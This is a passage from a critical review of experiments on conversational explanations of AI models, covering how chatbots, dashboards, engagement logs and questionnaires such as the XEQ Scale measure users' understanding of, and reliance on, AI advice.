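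He et al. predicted that the chatbots would lead to better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests did not support this. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. On an objective measure of understanding, the scripted chatbots did no better than the dashboard, and the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse than the dashboard and both scripted chatbots.

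After each decision, participants named the three features that had influenced it most. To compute this measure, the researchers compared each list with the AI system's own ranking of the 11 features according to SHAP. The AI system's top feature is worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. Points for the second and third places on the participant's list count for less, and the score is this weighted total divided by the highest possible total. In the usual version of this formula, someone who names the AI system's first, fifth and eighth features, in that order, scores 0.80.

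The score is meant to measure whether people understand which features matter to the AI system, but the question was about their own decisions. A participant could know that the AI system gives credit history the most weight, disagree, and name income instead. So the GPT-4 group may have understood the AI system less well, or may have reasoned differently from it. Lack of understanding seems more likely, because people who reasoned differently would probably have rejected more of its bad advice, but a simulation test would have been clearer. The GPT-4 chatbot was also not part of the preregistered plan, so the results about it are exploratory.

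The chatbots' advantages over the dashboard were small and not statistically significant, although the abstract says that a conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. The groups with a dashboard or a scripted chatbot did find the AI system more understandable and predictable than the group without explanations did.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

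He and colleagues suggest that people followed bad advice because of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency of people to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how the devices work, and then rated their understanding lower.

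Explanations of AI systems could create a similar illusion. A loan officer who reads that a recommendation was based mostly on credit history may feel able to judge it, even though they don't know when credit history should matter most. A fluent chatbot might strengthen this feeling because its answers sound complete.

Some evidence supports this. Participants who reported better understanding, more useful explanations or more trust also tended to rely too much on the AI system. But nobody measured the illusion itself, which would have meant asking people to rate their understanding, explain how the AI system reaches a decision, and rate their understanding again. The GPT-4 chatbot may also have argued well for the recommendation, and a good argument can persuade people who don't think they understand the system that produced it.

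Trust in the AI system tended to be lower in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with explanations, though not significantly so. This fits poorly with the idea that the GPT-4 group had the strongest illusion of understanding, because one would then expect it to trust the system most.

### Replacing only the form of help

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues gave all 42 participants the same dashboard and varied the help that came with it. Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, from 0 to 1,000. They could see a model's prediction and plots of how temperature, time of day and other features affected that prediction. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

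Half the participants could ask a large language model chatbot about the plots. The other half had a fixed list of questions and answers on how to read the plots. Everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions for new cases and answered questions about the model, without the chatbot or the list.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
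| Average error in bike rentals (lower is better) | 100.7 | 97.9 | Model alone: 120.6 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

None of the differences between the two groups is significant. Kruschel and colleagues write that they would expect little change with a far larger sample, because the observed effects are so small. This is too confident, because the difference in average error has a margin of error of about 13 rentals in either direction, while participants beat the model by only 21 on average. The chatbot could still have a useful benefit, although the experiment rules out a huge one.

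The study also had no group without help, so we can't tell whether the chatbot and the list both helped equally or neither helped. Participants made only modest use of both, and they may have learned most from the plots and the feedback. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger experiment that varies the plots, the help and the feedback separately.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, set up an even closer comparison between a chatbot and a dashboard. Both gave access to the same model of heart disease and the same three explanation methods: SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries. The chatbot's language model only chose which method to run. It did not receive the results, which the software displayed through fixed templates, so it couldn't embellish them. The GPT-4 chatbot in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, elaborated on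 the explanations it retrieved.

The study's five participants, all with a background in healthcare, used both tools and had no clear preference. The chatbot was easier to start with and kept its answers specific to the patient, while the dashboard showed information about the patient and the model side by side. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two. This is useful to designers, but the sample is too small to show whether conversation improves understanding.

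### Conversations that add information

In other experiments, conversation has produced large gains. The people who could converse also received information that the comparison group did not.

The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues had 120 participants, few of whom knew much about machine learning. They saw five images for which three classifiers gave the same answers, with each classifier's answers explained by heatmaps or highlighted regions from Grad-CAM or LIME. They had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The researchers had chosen images for which the best classifier had the most sensible explanation. For example, that classifier might use both the head and the body of a cat, while the others used only one of these or part of the background.

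Half the participants then chatted about one example with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The other half studied the same example for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. Then everyone repeated the test. With LIME, accuracy rose from 38% to 53% among participants who chatted and from 37% to 40% among those who didn't. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% among those who chatted and fell from 81% to 79% among those who didn't.

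The researchers matched the time spent, so time can't explain this difference. But the experts could tell people things that weren't on the page. Many participants asked what a deep learning model is, how the explanation method works or what the colours in a heatmap mean. The readers had to work out these answers or do without them. A well-written glossary might have closed some of the gap. The study shows that talking to an expert works better than rereading an explanation one doesn't understand, which is a weaker claim than saying that interaction works better than static explanation.

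*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the expert with a chatbot called EMCEE. To build it, the researchers had a language model write practice conversations, removed the answers that a second model flagged as false, and trained the first model on the rest. Twenty people used EMCEE, twenty used the language model without this extra training, and twenty read for 15 minutes. Each group was split across four explanation methods, so each combination of group and method had only five people.

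Averaged over the four methods, accuracy at picking the best classifier rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with the untrained version and 2 with reading. Both chatbots gave users the same freedom to ask questions, so EMCEE's advantage over the untrained version probably comes from the quality of its answers. Three raters checked a sample of 30 answers from each chatbot and judged 80% to 87% of EMCEE's answers factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the untrained version.

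A chatbot can also correct people's misreadings. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about explanations for a decision on a credit card limit, and found that people often drew conclusions that an explanation didn't support. For example, all nine looked at curves showing how the model's score would change with each feature, and assumed that the steepest curve belonged to the most important feature for the applicant. A curve's steepness shows how much the score would change if the feature changed, not how much the feature contributed to the current score.

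Access to more explanations did not reliably correct the misreading. When a dashboard showed participants the right explanation next to the wrong one, some took agreement between the two as proof that they had been right. An ordinary chatbot, which answered questions by showing the appropriate explanation, often failed to correct the misreading too. This evidence comes from nine interviews in which everyone tried the dashboard before the chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

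Xuan and colleagues then built two chatbots to address the misreading. If someone looking at the curves asks which feature is most important, the simpler chatbot explains why the curves don't show this. The full version, Explanation Navigator, also gives an explanation that does. An online experiment with 316 people compared both versions with the original explanation plus a brief note on what it shows. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without a chatbot. Six of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

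| Group | Spotted unanswerable questions, feature attribution | Spotted unanswerable questions, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People did better with a chatbot on the four questions that had an answer other than "cannot tell". With feature attributions, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. It should have fallen if people had learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. They could have learned to do that because about 78% of the questions they asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen, and the chatbots kept saying that the explanation couldn't show what they wanted.

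However, the researchers had given the chatbots a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered many of them. Other mistakes might be harder to correct. The experiment also did not compare these chatbots with an ordinary chatbot or a static warning. The sentence "steepness does not show importance" under the curves might have worked nearly as well for that mistake. But a page with every possible warning would be unreadable, whereas a chatbot can give just the warning relevant to the user's question.

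### When the chatbot understands the question

Users gain little from choosing their own questions if the system misunderstands what they ask. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots that had access to the same explanations of a diabetes model. TalkToModel, the older one, translates questions into a fixed set of commands and can lose track of what words like "it" refer to. The other uses a general language model to choose which explanation to retrieve, based on the whole conversation.

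Thirty people used both chatbots to answer questions about the data and the model. With the new version, they got 92.1% right, compared with 59.0% with the old one, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Eighty percent preferred the new version.

In principle, people were equally free to ask either chatbot what they wanted, but they had much less freedom in practice when the older one could not follow the conversation. An experiment that finds no benefit from a clumsy chatbot may therefore be weak evidence about interaction in general. However, participants could consult the chatbot while they answered, so the scores measure how well they could find information, not what they would remember. There was also no static comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues cite the experiment by He and colleagues as evidence that conversational explanations improve people's understanding of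 a model, although the experiment's tests found no such improvement.

### Why the results differ

The experiments are easier to reconcile when one looks at what the comparison group had.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Other group | What people had to do | Result for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | Report with all the answers | Menu of questions | Predict the model's output | Better |
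| He and colleagues | Dashboard with tabs | Chatbots with the same methods | Judge loan applications and name their reasons | No better, and partly worse with GPT-4 |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Plots and a list of answers | Plots and a chatbot | Predict rentals and answer questions about the model | No clear difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Reading | Human expert | Pick the best classifier | Better |
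| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Reading | Chatbots | Pick the best classifier | Better, especially with EMCEE |
| Xuan and colleagues | One explanation | Chatbots that correct misreadings | Say what an explanation does and doesn't show | Better |

In the last three rows, the people who could converse got answers that the comparison group never saw, and they did better. In the experiments by He and colleagues and by Kruschel and colleagues, the comparison group had access to similar information and could already choose what to look at, and conversation added little. Mindlin and colleagues' experiment is the only one in which the comparison group had the information but no menu, and the group with the menu did better.

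These results fit together if information and choice both help, and conversation helps mainly by supplying them. The claim that choice helps depends on a single experiment that excluded nearly half its participants, so it could easily be wrong. One could test it by letting some people choose their questions and showing others the same answers one at a time, in the same order.

Whether the dialogue follows a script seems to matter less. Mindlin and colleagues found a benefit with a menu, but He and colleagues found none with buttons. Free conversation helped when a human expert answered, made no clear difference to predictions of bike rentals, and coincided with the worst reliance in the loan task. A script restricts what people can ask, but it also helps keep the answers close to the explanation.

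Time spent also matters, but more of it doesn't always help. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with the GPT-4 chatbot took 62 minutes on average, almost twice as long as people with the dashboard, with no measurable benefit. Typing and waiting for answers also take time, so long sessions don't prove that people were paying attention. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the comparison group 10, so some of the chatbot groups' advantage could come from spending longer on the explanations. But Explanation Navigator still did better than the simpler chatbot, even though both groups took about the same time.

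The two experiments also used different tasks. Over-reliance could not show up in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment because participants never had to decide whether to accept the model's advice, while participants in He and colleagues' experiment never had to predict the AI system's output. A menu of questions might well help a trainee predict a bank's model and also make them too willing to follow it, but neither experiment could have detected both effects.

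### Satisfied users, better understanding and good decisions

A bank can't pick one outcome and assume the others will follow, because the effects can differ. Mindlin and colleagues' interactive group understood the model better without feeling that they did. The strong learners in that group relied heavily on asking what would happen if one attribute changed, yet both strong and weak learners rated this type of explanation the least useful. A designer who removed the lowest-rated explanation would therefore have removed one that the strong learners used often.

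People's sense of their own understanding can also improve faster than their performance. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used the untrained chatbot rated their understanding 0.8 points higher afterwards on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for EMCEE. The untrained chatbot had more than half of EMCEE's effect on these ratings but well under half of its effect on accuracy. Its users got less than half an additional image right out of five, on average. The groups were too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but a survey of perceived understanding would have made the two chatbots look more alike than they were.

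Reliance can change even when perceived usefulness and understanding do not improve. People with the GPT-4 chatbot did not rate the explanations as significantly more useful than people with the dashboard did, and they scored lower on the objective measure of understanding. Yet they gave up more of their correct decisions. A bank that surveyed these users would have found no sign of the problem. To detect it, the bank would have had to give them some bad advice on purpose and see whether they followed it.

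Users may even rate an explanation lower because a chatbot has helped them understand it. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people who learned about the limits of a feature attribution from the simpler chatbot rated the attribution as less detailed than did people who saw it without a chatbot. The attribution was equally detailed in both cases, but the first group had a better idea of what was missing.

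## Engagement and what it can be taken to show

Researchers often expect conversation to help because it engages people. He et al., for example, predicted that chatbot users would rely on the AI system more critically, partly because engaged users would reflect more on its advice. In their experiment, participants with the GPT-4 chatbot took the longest and gave up correct decisions most often.

Engagement is the attention and effort a person gives to explanations. It is attractive to measure because software can log every click over months without interrupting anyone, but the same log can come from a user who is learning, one who is lost or one who has stopped thinking.

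### Behaviour, thought and feeling

*A practical approach to measuring user engagement* (O'Brien, Cairns and Hall, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of engagement, following research on school students. *Behavioural* engagement is what people do, such as clicking, asking questions and coming back. *Cognitive* engagement is the mental effort they make. *Emotional* or felt engagement is how they react, for instance with interest or frustration.

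A trainee loan officer who opens every explanation while thinking about something else is engaged only behaviourally. Another might open one feature attribution and spend ten minutes working out whether a short job history would also rule out a smaller loan, but the log would record only one click. A third might enjoy chatting with the bank's assistant without thinking about its answers.

What people are engaged with also matters. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists engagement with the AI system as one purpose of an explanation, mainly for systems that recommend entertainment or educational content. Its example is how often users of a streaming service follow recommendations that come with explanations. In a bank, the same figure would measure reliance, and a rise could be a bad sign.

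### Clicks and questions

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles that tested explanations on users. They counted 126 measurements of the explanations' qualities or use. Only 13 of these recorded what users did with the explanations:

| What researchers logged | Times measured | A favourable reading | An unfavourable reading |
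|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on explanations | 5 | Interest | The first explanation was unclear |
| Time spent | 4 | Careful reading | Confusion, or an absent user |
| Whether people opened an explanation, or which types | 3 | Looking at the case from several sides | Not knowing where to look |
| How soon or how often people opened explanations after getting hints | 1 | Wanting to know more | Being stuck |

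The 13 measurements come from fewer than 13 studies, because one study of a tutoring system appears in three of the four rows. The numbers are low partly because about half the explanation designs in the survey were static, so users had little to click on. Tests of understanding were even rarer: the survey lists only two measurements of whether users could reproduce the system's reasoning. Its sample question for these isn't a simulation test, because it asks people whether they *believe* they could give a similar explanation.

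Raw counts also depend on how often people had a chance to ask. The researchers who studied the tutoring system therefore counted how many explanations students opened per hint they received. A bank could count requests per application, since an officer who handles 60 applications will probably open more explanations than one who handles 20.

In a conversation, more activity can be a sign of failure. When Nguyen and colleagues compared two chatbots, they counted repeated or rephrased questions as evidence that communication had broken down. Suppose one loan applicant asks about job history, loan size and the missed payment, while another asks three times what "credit utilisation" means. Both take three turns, but only the first learns anything new from the second and third answers.

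### Time on the page

Timers rarely measure reading alone, though reading time seems closer to thought than clicks do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and heatmaps about seven AI systems, once with an explanatory text written by a language model and once without. They recorded the time on each page, but said in advance that they would not treat it as a measure of *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands. The timer kept running while people entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab.

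The results justify this caution. Adding the text raised the median time per page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, or 6%. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw texts by an older language model, it rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, or 92%. Yet people's ratings of their own understanding rose similarly, by 0.35 and 0.43 points on a five-point scale. From the times alone, one would conclude that reading the texts took the earlier group a great deal of effort and the later group almost none. Truss and colleagues report the discrepancy without trying to explain it away.

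A very short visit to a page is good evidence that someone didn't read the explanation closely, but a long visit is only weak evidence that they did. One of the texts, about a faulty circuit board, has roughly 200 words, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time spent on ratings, so at least half the participants can hardly have read all of it. Of the seven pages, this one produced the largest rise in perceived understanding.

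An eye tracker can at least show whether people are looking at the explanation. Two studies in the survey by Zhang and colleagues used one. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations raised the median share of viewing time spent on the AI's advice from 18.8% to 23.7%. Some increase was likely, because that part of the screen had more to read. People also looked less intensely at the shift plan. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but people may have checked it less even though they still needed to.

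### Less time when the AI agrees

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw a feature attribution, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

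As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who saw it, 87% failed the check. They also spent less than five seconds on the AI's recommendation and explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the 283 people analysed, people took 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people read explanations closely only when they have a reason to question the AI. This is plausible, but the effect of agreement did not differ noticeably between the groups, even though one group saw no explanations. So some of the extra time after a disagreement probably went into reconsidering the decision rather than reading.

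Final choices made in less than two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than twenty seconds, perhaps because hard cases took longer. But the AI was right about 73% of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have done about as well as the people who decided quickly. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they used the explanations.

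More time also did not mean better judgement. People took about four times as long with text explanations as with no explanation, and text was also the most persuasive format. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 77% of disagreements where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong.

If users spend less time reading when the model agrees with them, their average reading time can fall over a series of cases even if their habits stay the same. Suppose a loan officer spends 20 seconds on the model's recommendation when it contradicts their own view and 11 seconds when it agrees. In the first week the model agrees with the officer in 60% of cases, and in the third week in 90%. The average time falls from 14.6 to 11.9 seconds, although the officer treats each kind of case as before. The rise in agreement is also ambiguous, because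 the officer may have become better at the job or may just have picked up the model's tendencies.

### Asking people how engaged they felt

The User Engagement Scale is a questionnaire about felt engagement with digital systems. Its short form has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Three statements cover each of these aspects:

- *Focused attention*, or being absorbed. *Juicy or Dry?* (2025), a study of interactive infographics, used the item "I lost myself in this experience".
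- *Perceived usability*, which includes how much frustration and effort people experienced. These statements are negative, so researchers reverse the scores by subtracting each from 6, as in *Beyond the TV* (2026), a study of virtual reality.
- *Aesthetic appeal*, or how attractive the system looks.
- *Reward*, which combines interest, fun and whether the experience seemed worthwhile.

The overall score is the average of all 12, so it can hide large differences. A trainee who finds a dashboard attractive and easy to use but hardly concentrates might score 2 for attention, 5 for usability, 5 for appearance and 4 for reward. Another trainee, absorbed in a clumsy, plain dashboard, might score 5, 3, 3 and 5. Both average 4. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a score for each aspect.

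The short form of the engagement scale was tested on data from 344 people who had used an experimental website to search for books. The estimated reliability of its four parts ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, where 1 would mean no random error, so the statements in each part measure something fairly consistently. This doesn't show that what they measure helps anyone understand an AI system. Earlier studies had mixed results when they compared scores on the full scale with people's behaviour or physical reactions. It is also unclear whether a loan officer should lose track of time while reading explanations.

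The short form takes five to ten minutes, so asking a trainee to complete it after each of 40 applications would add more than three hours. It is more practical at the end of a session. O'Brien and colleagues advise scoring each completion separately, which would let a bank see whether trainees' interest had faded between the first week and the third. They also warn that people may answer differently right after using a system than after a knowledge test. (The XEQ Scale has its own items on engagement.)

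### Two users who stop asking

A fall in requests for explanations does not necessarily show learning, even if people need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, as Miller expects. Suppose two trainees, Dana and Erik, each review 40 applications with a chatbot that explains the bank's model. Both begin with six requests per application and end with one.

| Measure | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
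| Requests per application, at the start and end | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 |
| Minutes per application, at the start and end | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 |
| Final decisions that match the model | 95% | 95% |
| "I understand how the model decides", from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct predictions on 40 new applications, before and after | 21 → 34 | 21 → 22 |

Dana has learned that a short job history counts heavily against applicants for large loans but hardly matters for small ones. She can now predict most decisions and asks only about those that surprise her. Erik found the first explanations sensible, decided that the model was reliable, and now accepts its recommendations. Only the simulation test in the last row distinguishes Dana from Erik.

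Giving both trainees some bad recommendations wouldn't necessarily show that Dana understands the model better than Erik does. She knows how it decides, but she may not know enough about lending to notice when it is wrong, so she might follow bad advice as often as Erik.

The test has limits too. A third trainee who got bored and stopped asking could get the same score as Erik, and the bank would have to interview both to learn why each stopped. Dana's improvement might also come from seeing 40 decisions rather than from the explanations.

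### Corrections that continued where the model was wrong

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that falling use can reflect learning. Furby and colleagues studied models that first identify features people can understand, called *concepts*, and then base their answers on them. In the card game Blackjack, for example, the concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Users could make an *intervention* by moving a slider to change a concept, then see whether the model's advice changed.

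In one study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Some had an accurate model and others had one that misread certain cards. Half of the participants had sliders for intervening on the model's concepts. Interventions generally declined from game to game when the model had identified the concepts correctly, but stayed at about two per case when it had got concepts wrong. The researchers conclude that people first explored how the model responded, then formed a mental model and intervened only where necessary.

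This is stronger evidence than a simple decline, because people who had become bored or begun to trust the model blindly would be expected to make fewer corrections too. But only 23 of the 52 people with sliders ever used them, and the averages seem to leave out anyone who didn't intervene in a given game. In one group of about 13 people, the average reached seven in the thirteenth game. The group made only 55 interventions in the whole study, so that average cannot have included everyone. If so, players who stopped checking would have dropped out of the average instead of lowering it, and the steady rate of two may describe only the people who were still paying attention.

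Correcting a concept also takes less understanding than predicting the model's advice. Players could see the cards, so they could notice that the model had misread an ace without knowing how it used aces. Furby and colleagues did not test whether players could predict the model's advice. The players who intervened also did not make significantly better decisions than those who didn't.

In the other study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. Seven used the sliders, in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Slider use fell sharply among those who also had heatmaps, while among those who had only concepts and sliders it fell at first but then recovered. With so few people, this could be chance, or participants may have had new questions about the later images.

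### When people have to interact

Some experiments require a minimum amount of interaction. A study by He and colleagues, for instance, let people end their conversation with a chatbot only after they had received at least two different explanations. This makes sense in a study of what people learn from explanations, because everyone has to see some, but it distorts any count of how many explanations people want.

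Suppose ten users would choose to open 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 explanations, an average of 1.5. If each has to open at least two, the average rises to 2.4 and eight of the ten have the same count. The count no longer distinguishes someone who wanted two explanations from someone who wanted none. It also hides change, since a user whose requests would have fallen from six to zero appears to level off at two. The compulsory explanations also add to the time users spend.

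Counting only requests beyond the minimum wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the first two explanations might satisfy some people who would otherwise have asked for more, and make others curious. A cleaner solution is to require interaction for the first few cases and then make it optional. Without a minimum, there may be too little use to study, as Kruschel and colleagues found when participants made only modest use of their chatbot.

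### Which measures to combine

Engagement data become much more useful when researchers collect a second measure that separates the likely interpretations.

| Engagement measure | Combine it with | What the pair can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per case over time | Simulation tests early and late in the series | Learning from boredom or blind trust |
| Explanations opened or corrected | Whether the AI was wrong in that case | Selective checking from giving up |
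| Time on an explanation | Whether the AI agreed with the user's first decision | A change in reading habits from a change in how often they disagree |
| Number of turns | Repeated or rephrased questions | Curiosity from failed communication |
| Time looking at the explanation | Time looking at the case itself | Extra attention from attention taken away from checking |
| Focused attention score | A test of what people remember | Absorption from learning |

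*Juicy or Dry?* uses the last pair, measuring both how much information people retained and how engaged they felt. The first pair matters most for a bank that wants to know why its trainees have stopped asking for explanations.

Testing, however, can change engagement. Spillner and colleagues ask how researchers could check people's understanding without prompting them to study the explanations more closely. A trainee who takes a simulation test after 10 applications may well read the next 30 explanations with another test in mind. The bank could avoid this by randomly dividing its trainees into three groups and testing one after 10 applications, another after 25 and the last after 40. This would show how understanding develops alongside requests without testing anyone twice, but the bank would need more trainees and couldn't tell how much any one of them had improved.

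## Questionnaires about the whole experience

A bank that doesn't want to test its trainees can give them a questionnaire about the explanations instead. Trainees can't revise for it as they could for a test, and one questionnaire can cover a whole series of explanations.

Members of the iSee project developed the XEQ Scale, a questionnaire for multi-shot explanations. Most of its statements come from older questionnaires, two of which researchers still use.

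### Two older scales

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand an AI system. Their *Satisfaction Scale* consists of eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. Users say, for example, whether an explanation seems complete, tells them how to use the system and lets them judge when to trust it. (*Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 version of the paper, lists only seven statements, without the one about trust.)

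There was originally a ninth statement, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". The researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each statement was essential. Many found the ninth confusing, perhaps because it was the only one for which agreement meant a worse explanation, and the researchers dropped it. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance with so few raters. The 42.75 is puzzling, because eight ratings of up to 5 can't add up to more than 40.

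Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a popular questionnaire about product usability into the ten-statement *System Causability Scale*. Users rate, for instance, whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work and whether they could change the level of detail. They also rate whether there were no inconsistencies between explanations, which they can judge only after seeing at least two. The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. The paper illustrates the scale with one doctor, who gave a heart disease risk calculator 43 points, or 0.86. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises the scale for putting brevity ahead of validity.

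The scores are also easy to misread. Furby and colleagues describe 0.68 on the System Causability Scale as an average response, which seems to come from the usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is average. But the worst possible rating scores zero on the usability questionnaire and one point out of five on the System Causability Scale. Neutral answers throughout give 50 out of 100 on the usability questionnaire and 0.60 on the System Causability Scale, and ratings that give a 68 on the usability questionnaire would give 0.74 on the System Causability Scale.

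Both scales can cover a series of explanations. The Satisfaction Scale refers to "this explanation", but *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) puts the scale's statements in the plural. A new scale for multi-shot explanations therefore has to do more than refer to several explanations.

### From 40 statements to 18

Wijekoon and colleagues collected 33 statements from existing questionnaires, including all of the Satisfaction Scale and the System Causability Scale. Few of these concerned interaction, so the team wrote seven more. After merging overlapping statements, they had 32.

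They then invited 38 experts on explainable AI to judge the statements, and 13 took part. The experts looked at three examples of explanation experiences: a chatbot that helps students choose courses, a system that detects fractures in X-rays, and a website for auditing welfare decisions. They then rated how relevant each statement was to the quality of such experiences. This was a test of *content validity*, which is how well the statements cover what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. For each statement, the researchers calculated:

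content validity index = (experts who rated it somewhat or extremely relevant) / (all experts)

The usual minimum is 0.78, which here means 11 of the 13 experts. Wijekoon and colleagues dropped the 14 statements with nine supporters or fewer but kept four borderline ones with ten. For the whole questionnaire, they aimed for an average index of 0.90 or unanimous support for 80% of the statements. The average was 0.88, and only four of the 18 statements (22%) had unanimous support, so strictly speaking the questionnaire met neither target. Without the four borderline statements, the average would have been 0.92.

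The 22% looks worse than it is, because unanimity is a very demanding standard for a panel of 13. If each expert independently had an 88% chance of approving any given statement, all 13 would approve only about 20% of the statements.

The statements the panel rejected matter more. Three of them were about users' control over the explanation: that they could adjust the level of detail, request more detail and express all their explanation needs. None of the 18 remaining statements covers whether users had any influence over what they saw. The experts may have reasoned that an experience can be good without such controls. Other experts disagree. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (Attanasio and Mortezapour, 2025) translated the System Causability Scale into Italian, and all 15 members of its expert panel considered the statement about changing the level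 of detail necessary.

As a result, someone who has only read a well-organised leaflet can answer the entire XEQ Scale. This is convenient for comparing a leaflet with a chatbot, because leaflet readers and chatbot users can fill in the same form. But the scale doesn't directly measure the back-and-forth interaction that distinguishes a chatbot from a leaflet.

Wijekoon and colleagues follow *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018), which recommends that both experts and future users judge a questionnaire's statements and treats experts alone as the minimum. Loan applicants or nurses might have judged it essential to be able to ask for more.

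### Four dimensions and three scores

Wijekoon and colleagues sorted the 18 statements into four dimensions. The table paraphrases them.

| Dimension | Intended meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The experience develops knowledge or competence | It helped me understand how reliable the AI is; the information was clear; I understand better how the AI works; it helped me build trust in the AI |
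| Utility | It helps people complete their task | I feel confident using the AI; I made better-informed decisions; the information suited my role; it was understandable for someone in my role; it helped me complete the task; it was detailed enough |
| Fulfilment | It supports the goals of the explanations | It met my expectations; the presentation suited my needs; it showed me that the AI performs well; it was satisfying; it answered all my questions |
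| Engagement | The quality of the interaction | The explanations were consistent; they arrived promptly and efficiently; the experience progressed sensibly |

A trainee who skims a series of explanations could still give it full marks for "engagement" if the explanations are consistent, prompt and sensibly ordered, because the term does not refer to attention or effort here.

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person's score is the average of their 18 ratings, and a dimension's score is the average of everyone's ratings of its statements. The system's score is the average of the four dimension scores. Engagement has three statements and utility has six, so each engagement statement counts twice as much towards the system's score as each utility statement. If a loan officer gives the engagement statements a 2 and all the others a 4, their score is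 3.67, but the average of their four dimensions is 3.50.

### Telling good experiences from bad

In the pilot study, 238 participants watched videos of someone else using one of two fictional systems: CourseAssist, the chatbot for students, or AssistHub, a website for welfare applicants. Each system had a good video and a bad one, which differed in the quality of the explanations and in how the conversation or visit went as a result. Participants then filled in the questionnaire.

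The first result concerns *internal consistency*, or how closely the answers to different statements go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σ*sᵢ*² / *s*²)

*M* is the number of statements, *sᵢ*² is the variance of the ratings of statement *i*, and *s*² is the variance of people's total scores. If the ratings were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the separate variances and alpha would be 0. When people who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The XEQ Scale reached 0.956, so the separate variances added up to about 10% of the variance of the totals.

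This value is high partly because the questionnaire is long. It implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.55, and three statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of only 0.78. Alpha also can't show that a scale measures just one thing. If nine statements measured clarity and nine measured enjoyment, with correlations of 0.8 within each half and 0.2 between the halves, alpha would still be 0.94.

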